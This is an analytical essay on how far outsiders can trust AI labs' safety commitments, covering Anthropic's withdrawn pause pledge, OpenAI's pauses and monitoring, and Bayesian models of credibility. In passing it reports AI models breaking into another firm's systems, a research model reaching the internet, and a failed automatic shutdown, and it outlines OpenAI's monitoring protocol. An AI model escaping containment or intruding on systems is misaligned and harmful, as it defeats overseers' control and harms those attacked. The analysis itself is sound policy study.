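The policy's wording supports Karnofsky, but employees' statements about it support Habryka. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that people relied on the promise and that Anthropic benefited. He quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says Anthropic and its staff used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to strict ones. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, disputed parts of this but conceded that many employees, including him, had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than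 they turned out to be, which he called poor judgement. Thomas had nothing to gain from admitting this, so it is good evidence that employees did give that impression. Karnofsky also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for it.

The critics argue that a company that gained trust by making a promise should lose some when it drops the promise. They don't insist that Anthropic should have kept the old policy regardless of the consequences. Habryka calls it unworkable and thinks abandoning it was right. Mowshowitz is glad that Anthropic announced the change openly and in advance, when it could have quietly rewritten the rule just before a release. The critics' argument seems right even if everyone at Anthropic acted in good faith, because the withdrawal is evidence about how long the company's next promise will last.

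Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to approve of it, with reservations. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the commitment and paused, at the risk of falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and used its escape clause, which would have given it a reason to play down the risk it was adding. Or it could do what it did, which they consider the most honest option. They still think Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals or board approval for releases above a certain capability. They also worry that other labs will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

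Several people had expected this. Habryka says he repeatedly told Anthropic staff that they could not achieve security against state hackers, and that the company would change the requirement before it had to meet it. Most of them dismissed him. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of the AI labs, said he had never put any faith in the policy. Both were right about this case. But Yudkowsky also said that, with one exception, he couldn't recall any AI company keeping a promise to do something expensive for safety later. OpenAI's slowdown of Astra six months afterwards doesn't fit that pattern well, although OpenAI only partly kept its promise.

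Habryka had also opened a forecasting market on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause, a possibility that Hubinger had taken seriously. According to Mowshowitz, the market stood at about 0% by 1 April 2026. By then Anthropic had already removed most of the commitments that could have forced a pause, so the figure isn't strong evidence of foresight. The market's probability a month before the rewrite would be more informative.

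### The trigger after the withdrawal

Outsiders rarely learn what would have happened to a withdrawn promise, but here they have a good idea. On 10 November 2026, eight and a half months after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based the finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing. In a safety report dated the day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

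This threshold is close to the old AI R&D-5. Williams and Freund explain that version 3.0 adopted the measure Anthropic already used for that level, which was whether AI could compress two years of progress into one. The match isn't exact, because Anthropic has since reworded the threshold and the old one concerned what a particular model could do. But the old policy required Anthropic to show that a model was below a threshold or treat it as having crossed it. An assessment that the company itself calls uncertain might not have been enough to show that a model was below.

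The old promise would therefore probably have required action by the end of 2026, and Karnofsky had expected that keeping it would take a pause or something equally drastic. Yet in the essay announcing Anthropic's pause on general releases that November, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

Anthropic's announcement adds a seventh declared threshold to the six from other cases. This threshold requires much less than the old one did, mainly progress on the Roadmap and outside review of its Risk Reports. A scorer should record the old promise as "withdrawn, then probably triggered". It doesn't count as a breach, but it belongs in any estimate of how often the public got the protection a lab had promised.

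### Amendments made close to a trigger

Anthropic's rewrite came months ahead of the threshold that mattered most. Anthropic had made a smaller change much closer to a trigger in May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 safeguards. Until then, the only insiders explicitly excluded from the threats that the ASL-3 security standard had to protect against were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, defined as anyone who had, or could request, access to systems that process a model's weights, so the standard no longer covered the employees best placed to steal the model.

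Anthropic called this a minor revision and explained it in the changelog of a later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The main danger at this level, it said, was that many amateurs would get help with weapons, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the filters than through theft. The few employees who could steal the model made little difference to that risk.

The argument is reasonable, but Karnofsky gives another reason to want the change. Some people at Anthropic had believed that the standard covered skilled employees with authorised access, and he thinks that goal was unrealistic in the time available. So Anthropic may have learned that the protection was unnecessary, but also had reason to think it couldn't provide it in time.

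The timing was probably not a coincidence. Anthropic amended its policy three times in the 611 days between the first version and the release of Opus 4. If it had picked the dates at random, the chance that at least one would fall in the last eight days is about 4%:

1 − (1 − 8/611)³ = 0.04

Changing or withdrawing a commitment just before it is tested doesn't prove evasion, because a careful lab also reads its rules most closely when it is about to apply them, and will notice their flaws then.

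On 8 July 2026, Anthropic made another change, to its threshold for automated research. It clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools dramatically sped up progress but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall rate constant. Anthropic wanted the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. METR later concluded that the risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but that they might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The amendment therefore came very close in time to a possible trigger. However, Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later, so the new wording did not let it avoid the declaration for long.

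OpenAI, by contrast, declared on 7 August 2026 that Astra might be Critical and slowed some of the work before announcing, on 18 August, that it would rewrite its framework. Outsiders could therefore see how it behaved while the old promise was in force. The rewrite matters for the next Critical model. OpenAI has since argued that companies should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it, which would be stricter than the old rule in one respect. But if the new framework lets OpenAI keep developing a Critical model as long as it has such a document, the promise to halt development will be weaker.

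Google's pledge on weapons applied all the time, not only after a trigger was met. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract, Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. In February 2025, it replaced both promises with general language about human oversight and respect for international law, and said that democracies should lead in AI at a time of global competition. Google withdrew the pledge because it had changed its mind about what it was willing to do, not because the pledge was badly worded.

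### Telling learning from evasion

Labs should revise rules that turn out to be wrong. Four things help an outsider tell a sensible revision from one that is merely convenient for the lab.

When a lab announces a change well in advance, critics can object before it takes effect. Anthropic's policy only requires it to publish a new version by the day that version takes effect. Thomas says staff could follow early discussion of something like version 3.0 from January 2025, but the public had no such warning. OpenAI did better by announcing in advance that it would rewrite its framework.

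A change to a commitment is more suspicious the closer it comes to the point where the commitment would apply. Two weeks before version 3.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic said it was struggling to rule out that a model had crossed the lower of its two old research thresholds. Version 3.0 removed the requirement to make a written case if that threshold was crossed, though Anthropic had already done some of that work in a report on the risk of sabotage by its latest model. Karnofsky argues that waiting until the last moment would have sent a worse message, and he is probably right. But withdrawing a commitment early also means that nobody sees whether the lab would have kept it.

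Honest mistakes should leave some rules too strict and others too lax, so a lab that is learning should tighten some of them. Most of the changes Zhu traced loosened them. Karnofsky answers that the first drafts were too ambitious. That could explain one round of loosening, but it would not explain a third or fourth well.

The best sign that a lab changed a commitment because it learned something is a new rule that addresses the same danger and can still force the lab to do something it would rather not do. Replacements need watching too, because they can also change. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. In July the company stopped promising to show the full reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised to show them to at least 200 employees.

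| Change | Timing | Direction | Replacement | Looks more like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: insiders and ASL-3 security, May 2025 | 8 days before the trigger | Weaker | None | Evasion, though with a plausible reason |
| Anthropic: commitment to pause, February 2026 | 8½ months before a similar threshold | Weaker | Reports, goals and some outside review | A mixture |
| Anthropic: automated research threshold, July 2026 | 4 months before it declared the threshold met | Narrower | Clearer wording | Learning |
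| Google: weapons pledge, February 2025 | No trigger | Weaker | General principles | A change of mind |
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework, August 2026 | Announced 11 days after the trigger | Depends on the new text | Depends on the new text | Undecided |

We can weigh these signs with Bayes' rule. Suppose a lab with a robust commitment has a 0.1 probability of weakening a rule just before a trigger without replacing it, and a lab with an opportunistic commitment has a 0.4 probability of doing so. The likelihood ratio is 0.25, so seeing this lowers the probability that the commitment is robust from a prior of 25% to 8%. If the lab instead explains the change months ahead and offers a partial replacement, the probabilities might be 0.3 and 0.4. The ratio is then 0.75, and the probability that the commitment is robust falls only to 20%.

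When a lab has amended a rule shortly before it was triggered, the scorer can also code the case twice, once under the version in force and once under the version from six months earlier. Anthropic kept its commitment under the policy in force when it released Opus 4. The wording it had used until eight days before the release would have required it to protect the model from its own skilled employees, so "partly kept" would probably be the better code for security under that version.

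## What a commitment kept at low cost says about a high cost

Commitments that are still in place when their trigger conditions are met are often the least demanding ones. Outsiders may see Calder hold back a model for two weeks, as it promised, and want to know whether it would do the same for six months. They can't use Laplace's rule to work this out, because the rule treats every case as equally hard.

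### The breaking-point model

Suppose Calder's commitment has a breaking point, a cost above which Calder would stop keeping it. Below that cost Calder always keeps the promise, and above it Calder never does. Outsiders don't know where the breaking point is, so their estimate of Calder's reliability at cost *c* is the chance that the breaking point is higher than *c*:

R(c) = P(breaking point > c)

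Days of delay are a simple measure of cost. An outsider might spread their belief about the breaking point evenly over a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000 days, which makes it equally likely to fall between 1 and 10 days, 10 and 100 days, or 100 and 1,000 days. The chance that the breaking point exceeds *c* days is then log(1,000/*c*) / log(1,000), which is 62% for 14 days and 25% for 180 days.

Now Calder pauses for 14 days. Its breaking point must be above 14 days, so the outsider rules out everything lower:

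P(above 180 | above 14) = 0.25 / 0.62 = 0.40

The chance that Calder would keep a 180-day pause has risen from 25% to 40%. A second 14-day pause would not change this, because the outsider already knows that Calder's breaking point is above 14 days. A 60-day pause would raise the chance to 61%. If Calder had refused to pause for 14 days, the chance would have fallen to zero.

The delay that matters is the one Calder expected when it decided. If its managers planned for two weeks, then learned that the filters needed six more and kept waiting, they showed they would accept a longer delay than they had first agreed to. If they expected six months and finished in two weeks, they also showed they were willing to wait more than two weeks, though outsiders would need good evidence of what they expected.

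All these figures depend on how the outsider spread their belief at the start.

| Starting belief about the breaking point | Chance of keeping a 180-day pause | The same chance after a 14-day pause |
|---|---|---|
| Even on a log scale, 1 to 1,000 days | 25% | 40% |
| Even on a log scale, 0.1 to 1,000 days | 19% | 40% |
| Even on a log scale, 1 to 365 days | 12% | 22% |
| Even on a log scale, 1 to 10,000 days | 44% | 61% |
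| As in the first row, but with a 10% chance that there is no breaking point | 32% | 49% |
| Even on an ordinary scale, 1 to 1,000 days | 82% | 83% |

After Calder pauses, the estimate still depends heavily on the top of the range, which a short pause doesn't help to find, but no longer on the bottom, because the pause rules out all the low values. On an ordinary scale, nearly all the possible breaking points are above 14 days, so an outsider who uses one expects Calder to pass the test and learns almost nothing when it does. A logarithmic scale seems more sensible for a quantity that could plausibly be days or years, but that is a judgement, and an outsider should try several spreads before quoting a number.

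Real labs are also less predictable near their breaking points. The same managers might agree to a pause in March and refuse the same pause in April because a rival has just announced a new model. One way to model this is to assume that a lab with breaking point *T* keeps a promise of cost *c* with probability 1 / (1 + (*c*/*T*)²). A lab with a breaking point of 28 days then keeps a 14-day pause 80% of the time, and a lab with a breaking point of 7 days keeps it 20% of the time.

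With this much noise, the first 14-day pause still raises the chance of a 180-day pause from 25% to 40%. The second now raises it too, but only to 45%. Ten 14-day pauses in a row bring it to 57%, about the same as a single 60-day pause would. A refusal to pause for 14 days still lowers the chance to less than 1%.

### Good behaviour while little is at stake

The calculation so far assumes that a lab with a very low breaking point would refuse even a short pause, but such a lab might pause for show. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust another person without knowing that person's motives. In the model, an enemy has good reason to act like a friend while little is at stake, because early betrayal would forfeit the chance of a larger gain later. Once the gain is large enough, the enemy exploits the trust.

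Suppose Calder is opportunistic and values the trust of customers and regulators at $100 million. If skipping a promised two-week delay would save it $20 million and skipping a promised six-month delay would save it $300 million, it will carry out the first and skip the second. A robust Calder would carry out both, so seeing it delay for two weeks doesn't help us tell whether it is robust or opportunistic.

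In the earlier example too, a pause is weaker evidence if some labs pause only to look reliable. If half the labs with breaking points below 14 days would do this, a 14-day pause raises the chance of a 180-day pause from 25% to 31%, instead of to 40%. If all of them would, the chance stays at 25%.

Sobel's model also explains how people can work together for a long time without a binding contract. Even an opportunistic lab adds the safeguards it promised as long as trust is worth more to it than any single breach. Those safeguards give real protection, but an outsider who relies on them should keep asking whether the next trigger will make a breach worthwhile.

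A long record doesn't remove this worry. *Reputation and Sovereign Default* (Amador and Phelan, 2018) models a government that switches between being unable to default and being free to default at any time. Lenders can't see which state it is in, because when it is free to default it borrows exactly as it would if it were committed, and they find out only when it stops paying. A lab's leaders could likewise lose their commitment after years of sincerely keeping promises, and act no differently until keeping one required a large sacrifice.

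This pattern can appear even if nobody at the lab is scheming. Managers may fully intend to keep a promise, then come to think it unwise when keeping it would put the lab six months behind a rival.

### What hard times show about borrowers

Governments that borrow abroad have left a long record of promises kept at high and low cost. Tomz and Wright (2013) point out in *Empirical Research on Sovereign Debt and Default* that foreign lenders have few ways to seize a government's assets, so it is not obvious why governments repay at all. Tomz (2007) argues in *Reputation and International Cooperation* that they repay mainly to protect their reputations. He divides borrowers into stalwarts, who repay in good times and bad; fair-weather borrowers, who repay only in good times; and lemons, who may default even then.

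An invented example shows why lenders need a crisis to tell stalwarts, fair-weather borrowers and lemons apart. Suppose a new borrower is equally likely to be each type. In a good year, a stalwart repays with probability 0.98, a fair-weather borrower with probability 0.95 and a lemon with probability 0.5. In a bad year, the probabilities are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.05.

| Evidence | Stalwart | Fair-weather | Lemon |
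|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Repaid in three good years | 49% | 45% | 6% |
| Then repaid in one bad year | 83% | 17% | 1% |

Three good years nearly rule out a lemon but barely separate the stalwart from the fair-weather borrower. Most of that separation comes from one bad year. A lab that has kept its promises only while comfortably ahead of its rivals is like the borrower in the second row.

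In Tomz's theory, a borrower's reputation changes when the borrower acts contrary to what investors expected. Repaying on time in a boom changes little, since everyone expected it, while repaying in a slump can convince investors that a borrower they suspected of paying only in good times will also pay in bad ones. Tomz tested the theory on three centuries of lending and found strong support for it. He also found surprisingly little evidence for the main rival explanation, that creditors forced governments to pay by threatening military action or trade sanctions, or by agreeing among themselves to cut off defaulters.

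Other researchers have mostly found that countries that have defaulted pay more to borrow than countries with clean records, as the theory predicts, according to Tomz and Wright, who note one study that disagrees. The higher rates show that lenders expect past defaulters to default again. Lenders risk money on this expectation, which makes it better evidence than opinion, though they can be wrong.

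In Fourakis's (2025) model, fitted to data on countries' credit histories, recent defaulters have poor reputations because they ran up debts rapidly before they defaulted, and the default itself reveals little more. Something similar may be true of labs. A lab that signs long contracts for computing power, which it can pay for only by releasing models on schedule, makes its promises harder to keep, and outsiders can notice this before any event triggers those promises.

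### When keeping a promise makes the next one harder

Keeping a promise can also lower the estimate of how reliable it is. In *Credibility of Policies versus Credibility of Policymakers*, Drazen and Masson (1994) studied governments that promise to hold their exchange rate fixed but devalue if unemployment gets too high. Holding the rate through a bad year suggests that the government will accept high unemployment to keep its promise. But if high unemployment tends to persist, that year also leaves the government closer to the point where it would devalue, so investors may trust the promise less than they did before.

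Drazen and Masson tested this on the gap between French and German interest rates. France had pegged its currency to Germany's through the European Monetary System, and investors who feared a devaluation would demand a higher rate to hold francs. The data supported the theory, although one pair of countries is a narrow test.

The breaking-point model can reproduce the effect. Before Calder's first 14-day pause, an outsider gives it a 62% chance of keeping its promise to pause. Calder keeps the promise, but a rival uses the pause to take its best customers, so another 14-day pause would now hurt Calder as much as a 100-day pause would have before. Given that Calder's breaking point is above 14 days, the chance that it is also above 100 days is 54%. Calder's next 14-day promise is therefore less credible than its first was, even though it kept the first.

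With these numbers, credibility falls only if the first pause makes the next one more than about five times as costly. Most short pauses probably raise the cost by much less. The risk is greatest for a lab that loses something it can't quickly win back, such as key researchers, a large investor or customers who have rebuilt their systems around a rival's model. It is smaller if rivals also pause or the lab catches up within a few months.

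A pause can also make the next one easier. A lab that has built secure environments for its training runs can reuse them, which may shorten its next pause. An outsider should therefore look at the lab's condition when the pause ended. If two labs paused for the same number of days, the one that came out with better safeguards and the same customers deserves more trust at the next trigger than the one that came out weakened.

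### What OpenAI's pauses cost

The length of a pause is easy to report, but it's hard to judge how much the pause set the lab back without also knowing how much work stopped. A rough measure is the number of days multiplied by the share of the lab's most advanced work that stopped, which gives the equivalent in days of a complete halt. The shares below are guesses based on OpenAI's descriptions.

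| | August pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 14 days | 6 to 11 days |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Training and testing of the most capable models, and their use with tools |
| Share of frontier work | 25 to 50% | 50 to 90% |
| Equivalent complete halt | 3.5 to 7 days | 3 to 10 days |

During the August pause, OpenAI continued with smaller training runs and evaluations, partly to gather evidence for restarting its largest run. The hold on that run may have set OpenAI back more than the two-week pause did, but an outsider can't measure the setback in days without knowing when the run would otherwise have started and finished.

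In the breaking-point model, a complete halt of 3.5 to 7 days raises the chance of a 180-day halt from 25% to between 30% and 35%. The September pause raises it further only if it disrupted work more than the August pause did. If the upper estimate of 10 days for September is right, the chance rises to 37%. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI's framework required neither pause, so these figures are a better guide to its willingness to stop work in general than to whether it would keep a written promise.

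The slowdown of Astra, which the framework did require, lasted at most 27 days before OpenAI released the model. If half the work on Astra stopped for all that time, the slowdown equaled a full stop of about 14 days. Work on OpenAI's other models continued, so the company as a whole slowed less.

A pause sets a lab back further when its rivals keep going. Anthropic did not join OpenAI's August pause, and Axios noted that the two companies might release models on different timetables while both prepared to go public. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra just over two weeks after the announcement, so it can't have fallen very far behind. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure, and a company has an interest in making its sacrifices sound large.

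OpenAI's new monitoring system may turn out to be a greater burden than the pauses. Automatic detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to other AI systems, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. If those models use a tenth of the company's total computing power, monitoring takes 2% of the total, which over a year equals about 7 days of the company's entire computing power. If they use two-fifths, it takes 8%, or about 29 days.

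The monitoring rules also create many small tests. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and Forlini reports that staff must pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI failed one of these tests in September, when its automatic shutdown didn't work. A faulty shutdown is mainly evidence about what a lab is able to do, while the breaking-point model describes what a lab is willing to give up. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the model literally, count the failure as a refusal to make a tiny sacrifice, and conclude that OpenAI would never keep a promise that required a large one.

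**Offsetting gains.** A lab that pauses training may recover some of its losses by using the idle chips to serve paying customers, if it can reassign them. On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of Astra was straining its computing capacity. OpenAI paused training nine days later, so the September pause may have cost it less than it would have in a month with capacity to spare. There is no evidence that OpenAI paused for this reason. The August pause came before Astra's release, so this gain probably did little to offset its cost.

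OpenAI may also have kept some of its staff by pausing. Several of its senior safety people had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that even more researchers would leave without a pause. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now comments on AI policy from outside the company, praised the August pause. A company whose models have just broken into another firm's systems is also in a better position with regulators and courts if it can show that it stopped to fix the problem.

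Nobody can reliably measure these gains, but each offset part of what OpenAI lost by pausing in August. After the Hugging Face break-in, the net loss may have been close to zero. If so, the pause would be almost no evidence of what OpenAI would do when stopping meant a large loss, however useful it was for safety.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

Anthropic risked much more in 2026 when it refused a demand from the US Department of War (the Defense Department). The dispute was over what a customer could do with Anthropic's models. The refusal is the clearest case of a lab keeping to a stated limit under heavy pressure, though it was not an invocation, because no model had crossed a danger threshold.

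American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic relied on the contract to maintain these limits because it couldn't see how the department used Claude and couldn't enforce them technically, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

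In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but insisted on keeping the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

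Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other federal agency. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. On 26 February Amodei replied publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

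On the afternoon of the 27th, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Letters dated 3 March formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. It was the first American company to be designated, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The law behind the designation concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems. Yet on 4 March the department's chief negotiator was still trading contract drafts with Amodei and wrote that they were "very close".

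Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. The district court in California blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism of the government. But the federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the designation under the other law, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

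Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the judges held the department had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's opinions. They also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought in late November that the full court would probably grant it.

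**What the refusal cost.** Anthropic told the district court that the full measures could eliminate 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers told it they were worried about the designation. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

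Anthropic was asking a court for help when it made that estimate, so it had a reason to choose high figures. The appeals court saw "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", MeriTalk reported in April. The California injunction also prevented much of the damage, and within weeks the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model. But in the autumn the company was still warning investors that government actions could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Its filing also listed the dispute as a risk, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

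How much Anthropic lost by refusing the contract term depends on which court is right. On the appeals court's view, the refusal led to the designation, while on the district court's view, the designation was largely a response to Anthropic arguing in public, and Anthropic might have lost only the contract if it had refused quietly. But Hegseth had told Anthropic directly what would follow a refusal, and Amodei refused two days later. He may have thought the threat was a bluff or that the courts would stop it, but he knowingly accepted a serious risk of losing far more than the $200 million agreement.

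The refusal also had benefits. It fitted the company's public image, and people who care about AI safety gave Anthropic credit for it, including some who had lost faith in its other promises. These benefits were uncertain when Amodei decided, and they look small next to the threatened loss.

### Whether steadfastness carries over

Anthropic's refusal would be very good evidence about a promise to pause if the same breaking point governed both. Suppose an outsider judges that defying the department was as costly to Anthropic as a 100-day pause. With the log scale from 1 to 1,000 days, the chance of a 180-day pause would rise from 25% to 74%. If the two breaking points have nothing to do with each other, the chance stays at 25%. An outsider who gives a 20% chance to a single shared breaking point should arrive at about 35%:

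0.2 × 0.74 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.35

There is direct evidence for a figure as low as twenty per cent. Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause on 24 February, the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum. That same week, it risked billions of dollars to keep a different promise. How firmly it held its positions varied even within the negotiation with the department, where it gave up most of its usage restrictions but kept two.

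The difference fits Anthropic's argument that a developer can't continue its safety research if it pauses alone. Turning down a customer loses Anthropic money and political favour but needn't slow its research much. The dispute therefore shows that Anthropic will give up revenue for some of its principles, but it is much weaker evidence that the company would give up its lead.

A comparison with OpenAI supports the same conclusion. OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*. Six months later, in August, OpenAI paused some of its training, and Anthropic said it had no need to. Someone who ranked the two companies by how they dealt with the Pentagon would have expected the opposite. This is only one comparison, OpenAI hadn't made the same promises about military use,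 and each company had its own reasons for what it did in August. Still, it is a reason not to treat steadfastness as a single trait that a lab either has or lacks.

Economists have found a reason why reputation might spread from one kind of promise to another. *Reviving Reputation Models of International Debt* (Kehoe and Cole, 1997) explains that a country that can save abroad gets only short-lived benefits from staying on good terms with its bankers, which isn't enough to make it repay. But a country usually has many other relationships that depend on trust, and if defaulting would damage those too, it has much more to lose. A lab would have the same incentive to keep its safety promises if customers, employees and regulators treated a broken one as a reason to doubt its word on privacy or pricing. However, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, many critics objected but often went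 on praising its stand against the Pentagon as a separate matter.

Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for standing up for what it believed in, but he is more hopeful that a lab will take a particular stand now than that it will keep a promise to take one later. The breaking-point model supports this distinction, because a lab that takes a stand today knows roughly what it is giving up, while a lab that promises a future stand has to guess, and it could have to give up far more than it ever has.

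Mowshowitz has also said he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic pauses for an extended period at an important cost to itself. The pause on general releases that Anthropic announced at the end of November could become such a case, even though no rule required it. On 5 December the pause was about a week old, and Anthropic could still develop new models and use them internally.

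## Signs that separate robust from opportunistic commitments

Besides the length of a pause, outsiders can look at whether a published rule called for it, what the lab admitted and who could check. But such a detail is evidence only if robust and opportunistic labs would show it at different rates. Almost any lab that pauses will say that it takes safety seriously. If both kinds of lab say so 99% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the statement doesn't help outsiders tell them apart, even if it is sincere.

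### What makes a signal hard to copy

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how a difference of this kind can last. In his model, employers can see applicants' qualifications but not how productive they are. Suppose a qualification raises a worker's pay by 1 and takes effort worth 0.75 from a productive worker and 1.5 from an unproductive one. Only productive workers will get it, so employers can rely on it as a sign of productivity even if studying for it teaches nothing useful.

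The same condition applies to a lab that wants outsiders to trust it. The benefit of being trusted must exceed the signal's cost to a robust lab and fall short of its cost to an opportunistic one:

cost to a robust lab < benefit of being trusted < cost to an opportunistic lab

Suppose Calder would gain $100 million if it earned the trust of customers and regulators by letting auditors read the records of all its danger tests and publish what they find. The audit would cost either kind of lab $30 million in staff time and delays. An opportunistic Calder would also lose the chance to quietly skip promised delays, which is worth $150 million to it. Inviting the auditors would therefore gain a robust Calder $70 million and lose an opportunistic one $80 million. If trust were worth only $20 million, neither would invite them, and if it were worth $200 million, both would.

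A pause separates robust labs from opportunistic ones less well, because both lose roughly the same revenue. The robust lab minds the loss less, since it also cares about the danger it avoids, but the difference may be small. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) makes the general point about states that a signal is credible because a dishonest sender would lose by sending it, and that an honest sender need not lose anything.

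Yoder adds that states trying to reassure others rarely have such convenient signals. A peaceful state that disarms to prove its intentions becomes easier to attack, so it may refuse, and others then can't tell it apart from a hostile state that refuses. Anthropic's case against pausing alone is similar. If Anthropic is right that pausing alone is dangerous, some labs with robust commitments won't pause either, so a refusal is weak evidence that a lab's commitment is opportunistic.

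Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They distinguish four kinds of costly signal by when the sender incurs the cost.

| Signal | When the sender pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it goes back on its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in test facilities |
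| Installment costs | In the future | Continuing checks on how a data centre uses its chips |
| Reducible costs | At the start, though it may recover the money later | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily |

In one of their cases, Anthropic had an early version of its chatbot Claude in 2022 but held it back until another company had released a similarly capable product. Imbrie and his colleagues consider this a credible signal because Anthropic gave up revenue it could not recover, and they contrast it with the frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT seemed to set off. Toner, one of those colleagues, sat on the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, so she had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic.

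They also observe that hardly anyone noticed the delay, because Anthropic explained it in the middle of a long document on its website. They count this as a failure of communication, but it makes the delay better evidence of Anthropic's commitment, since a lab that delayed a product just to win trust would have made sure people heard about it. Still, a young company might have had other reasons to wait, such as an unfinished product or too few chips, and no published rule required the delay.

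### When the lab acted

A lab that publishes a rule and a threshold in advance lets outsiders see when it breaks the rule. An opportunistic lab would rather decide each case as it arises. OpenAI took this risk in August 2026 by publishing, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, its 30-minute limit for dismissing a highest-priority alert. According to TechSpot, when a research model reached the internet a month later, a staff member acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the run continued for two and a half hours. Outsiders can call that late only because OpenAI had published the limit.

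A lab can easily copy this sign by publishing a threshold that no model will reach for years, or one it already knows it can handle, so a rule deserves credit only if the lab could plausibly have broken it.

Outsiders tend to imagine a rule when a lab hasn't stated one. Many people believed that Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier of AI capabilities, and were surprised in March 2024 when it advertised Claude 3 as better than its rivals' models. Their belief rested largely on private conversations and a passing line in a blog post. Others thought it unfair to hold Anthropic to expectations based on so little evidence. Anthropic could have prevented the argument by writing down what it was promising.

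A safety decision is also stronger evidence of a robust commitment if the lab made it before outsiders exposed the problem. Suppose a robust lab would stop a dangerous project that nobody outside knew about with probability 0.7, and an opportunistic lab would do so with probability 0.2, giving a likelihood ratio of 3.5. Once newspapers have reported the problem, the probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.8, which lowers the ratio to about 1.2. OpenAI's suspension of its long-running model is a good example of acting early. OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that the model had failed in ways its tests had missed, and nobody outside appears to have known before then.

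A lab can fake this by acting just before a story breaks, for example after a journalist has asked for comment. Outsiders should therefore compare the date of the lab's action with the date anyone outside the lab first knew, which may be well before publication.

A third sign is whether a rival was ahead when the lab invoked its commitment. Suppose a robust lab would pause with probability 0.9 when it leads and 0.4 when it trails, while an opportunistic lab would pause with probability 0.6 and 0.05. The likelihood ratio in favor of a robust commitment is then 1.5 for a pause while leading and 8 for a pause while trailing.

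| | The lab pauses | The lab refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A rival is ahead | 8 | 0.63 |
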